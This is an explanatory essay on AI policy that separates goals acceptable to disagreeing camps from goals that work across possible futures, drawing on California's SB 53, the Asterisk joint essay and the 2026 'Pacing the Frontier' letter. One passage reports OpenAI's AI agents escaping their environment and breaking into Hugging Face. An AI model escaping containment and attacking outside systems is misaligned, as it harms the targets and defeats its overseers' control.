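# Robustness across disagreeing stakeholders and robustness across possible worlds in AI policy

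## What are the two kinds of robustness?

Nobody knows how artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out, and the people who advise governments on it disagree sharply. Some expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Others expect machines that outperform people at nearly every task within about ten years, and fear that no one will be able to control them. Analysts and legislators therefore look for "robust" policy goals, but they use the word in two senses. A goal may be robust because people who disagree about AI all accept it, or because it does well however the facts about AI turn out.

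### One goal and two questions

A duty on AI developers to publish their safety practices illustrates the difference. California imposed one through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also earn more than $500 million a year must write, carry out and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and review it annually. A large developer that fails to publish, or makes false statements about its compliance, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

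Many people who agree on little else accept this duty. The California Legislature's analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic, one of the companies the law binds, endorsed it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, describes mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Illinois House passed the state's own version unanimously, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

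Forecasters with opposed views of the future accept the duty too. In 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows, and two writers who expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures. But the support has limits. The White House fought a similar bill in Utah, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 itself, so some of the acceptance required concessions.

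The other question is in which scenarios the duty helps. A scenario, or possible world, is one consistent way the facts about AI could turn out. If AI spreads slowly and does its damage through the people and firms that use it, published frameworks and incident reports help regulators learn how systems fail in practice. If AI companies instead automate their own research and their internal capabilities advance rapidly, outsiders badly need to know what is happening inside them, and compulsory disclosure is one of the few ways to find out.

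So the duty appears to help in both cases, but how much is less clear. An annual review is slow if capabilities change within weeks, and a published framework is of little use where the state cannot check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, needs that counting endorsements would not have revealed.

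### Definitions

Stakeholder robustness means being acceptable to camps that disagree with one another. A camp is a group with a recognisable common position on AI policy. Four recur in the American debate: accelerationists, who want AI built faster; AI ethics advocates, who concentrate on harms such as bias and exploitation; national-security hawks, who see a contest with China; and safety advocates, who fear catastrophe. Whether a goal is robust in this sense depends on which camps one asks and how much support counts as acceptance. Campaigning for a goal and merely tolerating it both count, but a coalition of camps that merely tolerate the goal is easier to break.

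Scenario robustness means performing acceptably, by a stated criterion, in every scenario considered. It too depends on the choice of scenarios, a measure of how well the goal is met in each, and a standard for "acceptably". Published definitions differ in what they vary between scenarios. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats robustness as whether policies and institutions keep working when assumptions fail, signals are ambiguous or conditions shift unexpectedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mostly varies the date. It says some investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route, and its examples for AI laboratories are safety research and the capacity to evaluate models. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, are based on the assumption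 that powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it is far off.

*The coordination gap* also describes two ways in which brittle policy fails, which correspond to the two properties. They are gridlock, where the parties cannot agree on the underlying assumptions, and overconfidence, where a plan fails because the future departs from the forecast. Stakeholder robustness is a remedy for gridlock but not for overconfidence, since a plan that everyone supports can still be overconfident.

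### Narayanan and Kapoor's two principles

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the clearest published statement of the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics in the joint Asterisk essay, ask what a policymaker should do when experts hold incompatible views of AI and no experiment is likely to reconcile them.

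They reject two obvious answers. One is compromise, which they argue fails because some measures help in one future and do harm in another. Nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, might contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it concentrates the market and makes things worse. Releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, might help if AI is a normal technology but make a superintelligence harder to contain. A compromise between two such measures may not be safe in either future.

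They also reject cost-benefit analysis, which requires a probability for each outcome. A sound probability needs either a record of similar cases, such as the car accidents used to set insurance premiums, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker. They think AI risk has neither, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose two principles instead. "Value pluralism" means preferring policies "acceptable to stakeholders with a wide range of values", and avoiding restrictions on freedom that stakeholders could reasonably reject. They tie this principle to legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people dispute. "Robustness" means preferring policies that stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if their key assumptions prove wrong. In the terms defined above, value pluralism is close to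 stakeholder robustness but adds a moral standard, because a camp can reject a policy unreasonably. Their "robustness" is scenario robustness with a lenient criterion.

Narayanan and Kapoor are parties to the dispute they want to manage. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project from the *AI 2027* side, attacks six of their theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that speculative risks can be set aside. A reader can accept their two principles and still reject their forecast, but it is harder to sort particular policies neutrally. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals into four groups and describe three as "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. These include transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and early warning systems. The fourth group, which includes open model releases, helps if AI is a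 normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it, cautiously and with a readiness to change course, which by their own second principle is a bet on one scenario.

They also hope that people with very different beliefs about AI will agree on the three "no regret" groups. They therefore expect policies that hold up across scenarios to win acceptance. This separate claim may be right, but the essay doesn't test it.

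### Acceptance, enactment and results

Political feasibility is how likely a goal is to be enacted and kept if someone tries. It differs from stakeholder robustness because legislatures and executives give certain people the power to block a goal, and those people may belong to any camp or none. The two are easy to confuse, since a goal that every camp accepts should be easier to enact.

Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican, Doug Fiefia, wrote it, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the Republican White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A bill with such an opponent was arguably never stakeholder-robust, but its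 fate depended more on who objected than on how many camps did. In Connecticut, by contrast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Acceptance by every camp is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a bill to become law.

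Experts keep the two judgements apart when a questionnaire asks for each one. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study (a survey in repeated rounds) on European AI policy, asked its panel to rate possible developments separately for desirability and probability. A majority considered strong global AI governance highly desirable, but the panel rated its probability considerably lower. Feasibility can also change quickly. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) counted at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after that month's American midterm elections. Although the White House stayed Republican, the result changed the prospects of every federal AI bill. It did not change what any of those bills would do in a given scenario.

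The definition includes "kept" because a policy may not last after it is adopted. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so SB 53 was already under threat when it came into force.

Even a law that survives may achieve little. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Nine months later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treated as open which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The law's purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Whether it does so depends on those basic choices, which no vote in the California legislature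 could guarantee.

### A two-by-two table

A goal can pass or fail each test separately, so there are four combinations. The placements below rest on arguments and a few public endorsements and votes, so better evidence could change any of them.

| | Performs acceptably in every scenario considered | Does harm in at least one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **The camps accept it** | A duty to publish safety practices | Spreading AI through the economy |
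| **At least one camp rejects it** | A worker-retraining fund financed from data centres | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |

The publication duty belongs in its cell because it has the support described above and because Narayanan and Kapoor judge that transparency helps unconditionally. The White House letter on Utah is evidence against this placement, but the administration wants a single national standard, so it may have been objecting to state legislation more than to publication.

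Spreading AI through the economy is the hardest policy to classify. Both sides in the Asterisk essay consider it generally good, though they do not mean forcing AI into everything as fast as possible. They also agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, behaving in ways their developers did not intend, and that evaluations will often miss this. If such systems become very capable, an economy that depends on them has more to lose. The agreement is also narrow, because the essay covers the views of two groups of forecasters, and AI ethics advocates worried about working conditions might well reject the policy.

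Senator Mark Warner proposed the retraining fund in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as drawing on revenue from the depreciation of AI data centres. If AI displaces many workers, the fund helps them, and if it displaces few, the loss is mostly money. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise list protecting equitable labour markets among the policies that help regardless. Accelerationists have a reason to oppose a fund that draws on the infrastructure they want built, though this is inferred from their position rather than from a recorded vote.

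In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium would also have kept states from regulating in response if AI caused serious harm and Congress failed to act. Its defenders could answer that federal law would have filled the gap, but that assumes a future in which Congress acts.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper in favour of AI policy agreements among people who support them for different reasons, warns against vague formulas such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Every camp can sign that pledge, and it does no harm in any scenario because it has no effect. Under a standard of "at least not harmful", it would sit beside the publication duty in the top left cell of the table. This is one reason scenario robustness needs a stated and fairly demanding criterion.

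### Why the two get confused

Part of the trouble is that "robust" has several meanings. In the Delphi panel's phrase "robust instruments" of global governance, it simply means strong and well established. Careful writers also confuse the two kinds of robustness. Writers in Asterisk hope for legislation that can be "broadly agreed upon regardless of the particular AI timeline", which treats agreement among people and robustness to different timelines as one condition. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) do something similar at greater length in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. To make polarised debates productive, they argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: arrangements under which people keep meaningful agency, and enough international stability to build them. They are offering a claim about what a good future requires as a basis for agreement.

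People tend to identify camps with the futures they expect, which makes the confusion worse because consulting every camp then looks like checking every future. The title of *AI 2027* is a date, and Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, after their own forecast, as they explain in *AI as Normal Technology*. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compared manifesto-style documents from three sides of the debate, focused on existential risk, acceleration and the critique of AI, and found a deterministic picture of the technology in all of them.

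But a camp is a group of people with a spread of beliefs and a set of values. When the joint essay appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors who took part gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top human experts in every area, so even they thought the scenario in their title was faster than the most likely course. Two camps can also expect the same future and want opposite things from it. Some scenarios may have no camp behind them, so consultation will not bring them up.

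Still, the shortcut might work more often than the reasoning behind it would suggest. If camps that expect different futures each examine a goal against the future they expect, and all of them accept it, their agreement is some evidence of how the goal would perform across those futures. But they may instead accept it because it requires little of them, because they interpret its wording differently, or because legislators have already removed whatever any of them disliked. Agreement would then show only that the goal can pass, not how it will perform. The question is whether the camps' agreement on current goals is evidence of scenario robustness or only of political feasibility.

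## Who are the camps, and what divides them?

The strength of a joint endorsement as evidence depends on what the endorsers disagreed about beforehand. They may disagree about facts, such as how soon AI will outperform people. They may expect the same future but value different things in it. Or one may profit from a policy that would cost the other money. The American camps disagree in all three ways, but only disagreements about facts correspond directly to differences between scenarios.

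The camps are also fairly new in their present form. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the debate into "doomsayers" who feared extinction, "reformers" who fought bias and exploitation, and "warriors" who talked about China and terrorism. They mostly sided with the reformers. They gave accelerationists no faction of their own, and mentioned the investor Reid Hoffman's call to speed technology up only in passing, under the warriors. Two years later, Hausenloy (2025) surveyed the groups around the Trump White House and judged that accelerationists had the most influence.

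### The four camps

Accelerationists expect AI to do enormous good and regard delay as the main danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has described AI as possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created. Hausenloy recounts that Andreessen dismisses the fear that AI will kill people as a "category error", because he sees AI as only mathematics and code. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, told the White House in 2025 to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors" and to spare developers rules based on speculation. Like Google, Meta and OpenAI, it asked for federal preemption, meaning national law that overrides state law. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes this submission and many others to the government's AI Action Plan. Another venture firm, True Ventures, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Investors and AI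 companies make up much of the camp, so it has an obvious stake in the debate.

David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", puts the accelerationist case more cautiously. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling uncontrollable superintelligence and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", though he thinks people have exaggerated both far beyond the evidence. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed federal body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

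AI ethics advocates base their case on harm that has already happened. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, listed wrongful arrests, refused loans and barriers to housing in its submission, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants public notice and comment before government agencies buy AI systems. Prominent advocates include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, formerly co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. The camp values equal treatment and civil rights above speed. Its case hardly depends on forecasts, since it would stand even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The people these advocates speak for have the most to lose from faulty systems, and their organisations also compete with safety advocates for money and attention.

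National-security hawks expect AI to determine which country is strongest. In January 2025 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's departing national security adviser, said the next few years would decide whether AI leads to catastrophe and whether "China or America prevails in the AI arms race". Hausenloy puts Sullivan's Republican successor, Mike Waltz, in the same camp. Hawks ask for export controls on advanced chips, security testing, and more AI in defence and intelligence. More AI in defence and intelligence benefits contractors such as Microsoft and Amazon, which both asked for it and sell cloud computing to agencies that handle classified material.

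Safety advocates think AI may become more capable than people and escape their control. The best-known scientists among them are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the field's dominant methods, and the best-known executive is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move far too slowly for a technology that went in four years from barely producing a line of coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Safety advocates will give up some speed to avoid a catastrophe. They ask for enforceable standards and for testing before release, and Anthropic told the White House that if AI systems pose critical national-security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test". Such a rule would cost a small competitor proportionately more than it would cost Anthropic, so Sacks accuses the company of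 "regulatory capture", using regulation to shut out rivals.

### Facts, values and interests

Sacks and many ethics advocates both doubt the more alarming predictions about superintelligence. Sacks sees no evidence for them, and Schneier and Sanders quote the historian David Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with present suffering. If both are right and AI remains an ordinary technology, Sacks would want government to leave developers alone, while ethics advocates would still want an audit before a police force or an employer relies on the software. Their disagreement is partly factual, such as over how often these systems discriminate, and research could narrow that part. But knowing when superintelligence will arrive would not settle how much speed to give up for fairness.

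Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, instead pairs accelerationists with safety advocates. He thinks both see the technology as transformative and want its potential realised, but differ over policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's remark about mathematics and code. The most likely explanation is that some accelerationists doubt that superintelligence is coming, while others expect it and want it soon. Both groups are averse to regulation. Accelerationists' acceptance of a measure therefore does not show whether it suits a world of slow or fast progress, unless one knows which accelerationists examined it and what they assumed.

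Hawks share a goal, which is to keep the United States ahead of China, but they disagree about the facts. According to Hausenloy, those who see little danger in AI itself want to speed up American development by cutting regulation and easing permits. Those who fear losing control of advanced systems prefer to hold China back, and the most extreme would have the United States restrain its own development in return for a Chinese commitment that inspectors could verify. A hawk who changed his mind about whether people can control a superintelligence would probably support different policies while still wanting the United States to stay ahead.

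Commercial interests are most visible in debates over exports. Accelerationists and hawks both invoke the race with China, but when hawks sought to restrict sales of advanced chips, the chip designer Nvidia lobbied against export controls. The Trump administration imposed strict controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. AI companies are similarly divided over open-weight models. Meta, which was releasing such models, told the White House that exporting them would spread American technical standards. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, asked for export restrictions on the weights of certain powerful models. Each company's view of the national interest matched its business, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but does not make the argument wrong.

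Safety advocates also disagree among themselves about tactics. Leicht, writing before the midterm elections, urged them to accept federal preemption of some state laws in exchange for narrow federal rules on the most advanced models. Others prefer to stay allied with child-safety groups and trade unions, which oppose preemption because it would override their preferred measures. Leicht doubts that these allies would fight for a clause on advanced AI if dropping it would get the rest of a bill passed.

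### How positions cluster

Carvão and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on who holds which view. The White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan between 6 February and 15 March 2025 and published 10,068 of them. The researchers read 45 closely, mostly from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all the comments by type of author and by worldview, with up to two worldviews per comment. After they discarded 485 as frivolous, irrelevant or vague, 9,583 remained: 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", a category that included private individuals, universities, trade associations and JPMorgan Chase.

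The scheme has six worldviews. Three have the same names as camps defined above: accelerationists, safety advocates and national-security hawks. "Public Interest AI" is close to the ethics advocates. "Responsible AI Advocates", including IBM and Microsoft, also talk about fairness and accountability but prefer voluntary standards to legal duties. "Open AI Innovators" want open models and shared data, and they cut across the other groups.

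Carvão and colleagues found little agreement between industry and civil society, and most of it was rhetorical. Companies wanted one national framework, while advocacy groups tended to welcome state experiments. Companies seldom mentioned discrimination, and almost none put safety first, though Anthropic did. Within industry, positions varied with business model. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and older suppliers of business software and hardware were the most willing to discuss trust and documentation. The large technology companies agreed most readily on public and private investment in energy, computing and training.

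A company often belongs to more than one camp. Anthropic is both a safety advocate and a hawk, and Amazon is both a hawk and an accelerationist. A list of a bill's corporate supporters is therefore a poor guide to how many camps support it, because a company in two camps may represent both or neither.

The automated sorting deserves some caution. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of author about 99 percent of the time but on worldview only about 85 percent, and two models can agree and both be wrong. Part of the border between the accelerationist and hawkish camps also comes from the wording of the prompt, which gave "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but told Gemini to classify comments about American leadership in international competition as hawkish. Because people choose whether to respond to a government request for comments, the collection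 is a good record of what organised groups ask for but a weak guide to public opinion.

Academic research shows a milder divide between ethics and safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while the safety papers dealt more with anticipating what more capable systems might do. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance appeared in both. But sharing a research topic does not imply agreement on policy, and papers from two conferences and a few dozen laboratories leave out most campaigners in either camp.

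Some people fit none of the four camps. Among the civil-society comments, 463 received no valid second worldview. Carvão and colleagues describe these comments as deeply hostile to the current direction of AI, especially to training on copyrighted work, which many commenters called theft. Some commenters wanted to halt development. Hausenloy identifies a populist right, including Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, that distrusts Silicon Valley on religious grounds and fears for workers' jobs.

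### How the lines moved in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That day akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatures, which had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later put the total at 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

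The letter's signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use and did not call for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) found the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem the signatories hoped to solve, which is that the companies might all prefer a slower pace, but any company that slows down alone falls behind.

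OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. This was a considerable shift for OpenAI, which Carvão and colleagues had classed as accelerationist a year earlier. The same summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier model work in response. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

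Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs of AI improving itself, and argued that companies should increase capabilities more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises Amodei's three proposed steps: outside evaluators inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Coordination between competitors may break antitrust law, so Amodei also asked for waivers.

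Several rivals agreed within days. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too and saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but insisted that open models must thrive and that a handful of companies should not control the technology.

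Sacks and Karpf both attacked Amodei's motives, suspecting self-interest, but they disagreed about regulation. Sacks opposed it and wanted fewer rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself and wanted someone other than the companies to write the rules. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

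President Trump rejected the idea outright. His reason, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September, according to Grech, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. So by autumn, the heads of the largest American laboratories were closer to the safety advocates on how fast AI should advance than to Trump, whose deregulation some of them had sought.

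Two groups funded with AI money opposed each other in November's midterm elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that donors to Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by the Public First network won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. These win rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

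Voters were more hostile to AI than either group. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats who won by campaigning against the industry, and quotes Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, promising to protect jobs and freedom from "AI billionaires". Leicht had predicted that public anger would marginalise both accelerationists and safety advocates. Wiener's victory suggests that safety advocates have not been fully marginalised, but their new allies in Congress will face voters who care more about jobs and data centres.

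The accelerationist network also lost support among its own backers. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Donalds won after supporting state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed.

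## What do the camps in fact agree on?

None of the best-known agreements on AI policy has the backing of all four camps. Each unites two or three camps that usually argue with one another, and accelerationists are nearly always missing. The recurring measures are disclosure by AI companies, outside audits and more technical staff in government. Surveys of experts and voters find wide agreement that AI needs rules, but much less on who should write them.

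### Common Ground

The joint essay in Asterisk is the most detailed agreement between people with opposed forecasts. It began at a two-day workshop hosted in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants, who included three of the essay's six eventual authors, looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find so few. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then wrote a first draft from conversations there and at other events. The other five authors edited it until they were satisfied it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025. Because the essay contains only what all six could accept, it is a poor guide to how much they still disagree about.

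Five of its eleven points are forecasts, and these explain much of the agreement on policy. The authors all expect AI to remain a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning that it matches top human experts at virtually everything. None of them thinks that is likely before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides were therefore choosing policies for a few years about which they make similar predictions, and they disagree mostly about what comes afterwards.

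All six consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also would not let today's systems control nuclear weapons, run data centres or make government decisions on their own. But they disagree about how long safeguards other than alignment will work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such safeguards to help manage AI generally. The *AI 2027* side expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, and so considers solving alignment extremely important.

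The most concrete proposals concern transparency and auditing. The authors want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal "safe harbours" for outside researchers, and detailed reports in which developers explain why they believe their systems are safe. They want government officials to have enough technical expertise to follow AI's progress and evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. Officials could also coordinate defences that people outside the AI companies have to put in place.

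Finally, both sides think that rapid gains in capability made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside the company could oversee them or respond. OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate AI research. The *AI 2027* side expects this to set off rapid self-improvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a shortage of real-world data to slow it down. Both sides want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, safety incidents, evaluation results and the rules companies try to instil in their models. This would be a demanding requirement, since it covers work that companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

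The authors write that they see many actions as sensible "in any possible future world". Six people with two broad forecasts can't establish a claim that broad. For example, they don't discuss a future in which disclosure by American companies helps a Chinese rival overtake them, which a national-security hawk would probably have raised.

No hawk or accelerationist took part. The authors represent two views of where AI is heading, which falls well short of representing all four camps. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague are safety advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality and concentrated power, as many ethics advocates do, but they don't speak for that camp. The essay also lacks the details a bill would need, such as which companies must disclose, who appoints the auditors and what happens to a company that refuses. It doesn't mention open-weight models or nonproliferation,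 although Narayanan and Kapoor discuss both in their own essay.

### The "no regret" list

Narayanan and Kapoor had already given a longer list in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some of their "no regret" measures protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Others build the capacity to respond to problems, through research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public education about AI. The rest are more direct precautions, including early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers guarding against cyberattacks, to adopt AI.

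The joint essay shows that their hope of wide agreement on these measures was partly met. Seven months later, the *AI 2027* side had agreed to disclosure, government expertise, and protection for researchers and whistleblowers. The essay doesn't mention the free press or public education.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their strongest claim about transparency, for which they say "no compromise is needed". They add in brackets that policymakers would still have to balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders, which they consider a mostly separate matter. It may be separate from how AI turns out, but it matters a great deal for stakeholder robustness, because the companies that would have to disclose are the ones most likely to object. Lobbying led to this kind of compromise when it weakened California's SB 53.

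### Agreement without shared reasons

People can support the same measure for different reasons, which legal theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Two judges might both rule that a police search was unlawful, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the state. Sunstein observed that people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also discussed the reverse, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires. He considered agreement on abstractions crucial to making constitutions and agreement on particulars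 crucial to living under them.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They wrote about scholars of AI's near-term harms and scholars of its long-term dangers, two groups that correspond roughly to the ethics and safety camps. Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement can't be resolved soon and a practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups could support norms of caution about publishing AI research that others might misuse, some because they fear the abuse of vulnerable people and others because they fear the open development of very advanced AI. Both could also support limits on AI that manipulates what people see and believe, either because they oppose commercial surveillance or because they fear that one generation could impose its values on all later ones. The other two areas Stix and Maas suggest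 are disinformation and military AI. They could point to years of collaboration only on military AI.

Stix and Maas also explain why unity might be worth the trouble. They credit scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, and who kept to a few concrete policy goals despite their varied backgrounds, with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. They think nanotechnology researchers, who quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, missed a chance to influence policy. But they admit that an agreement without shared reasons can be brittle, since nobody has worked out when it should stop applying. It can also end a debate before the two groups find a policy that both would have preferred.

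Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, based a policy programme for Washington on a similar argument. They proposed more AI expertise in government, better methods for measuring what AI systems can do, independent auditors, a public system for tracking incidents, compulsory disclosure and clear legal liability for harm. They drew the list from their own research and conversations with advocates, and expected it to satisfy "doomers" and "ethicists" for different reasons. They wanted these two camps to join forces to overcome technology companies and their investors, so the common ground is between two camps against a third. The article mentions hawks only as people some safety advocates sympathise with.

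### The left-right declaration

The broadest coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute organised it. This think tank is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute dates the text to a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans, and the coalition announced it on 4 March. The website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They include Steve Bannon, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups.

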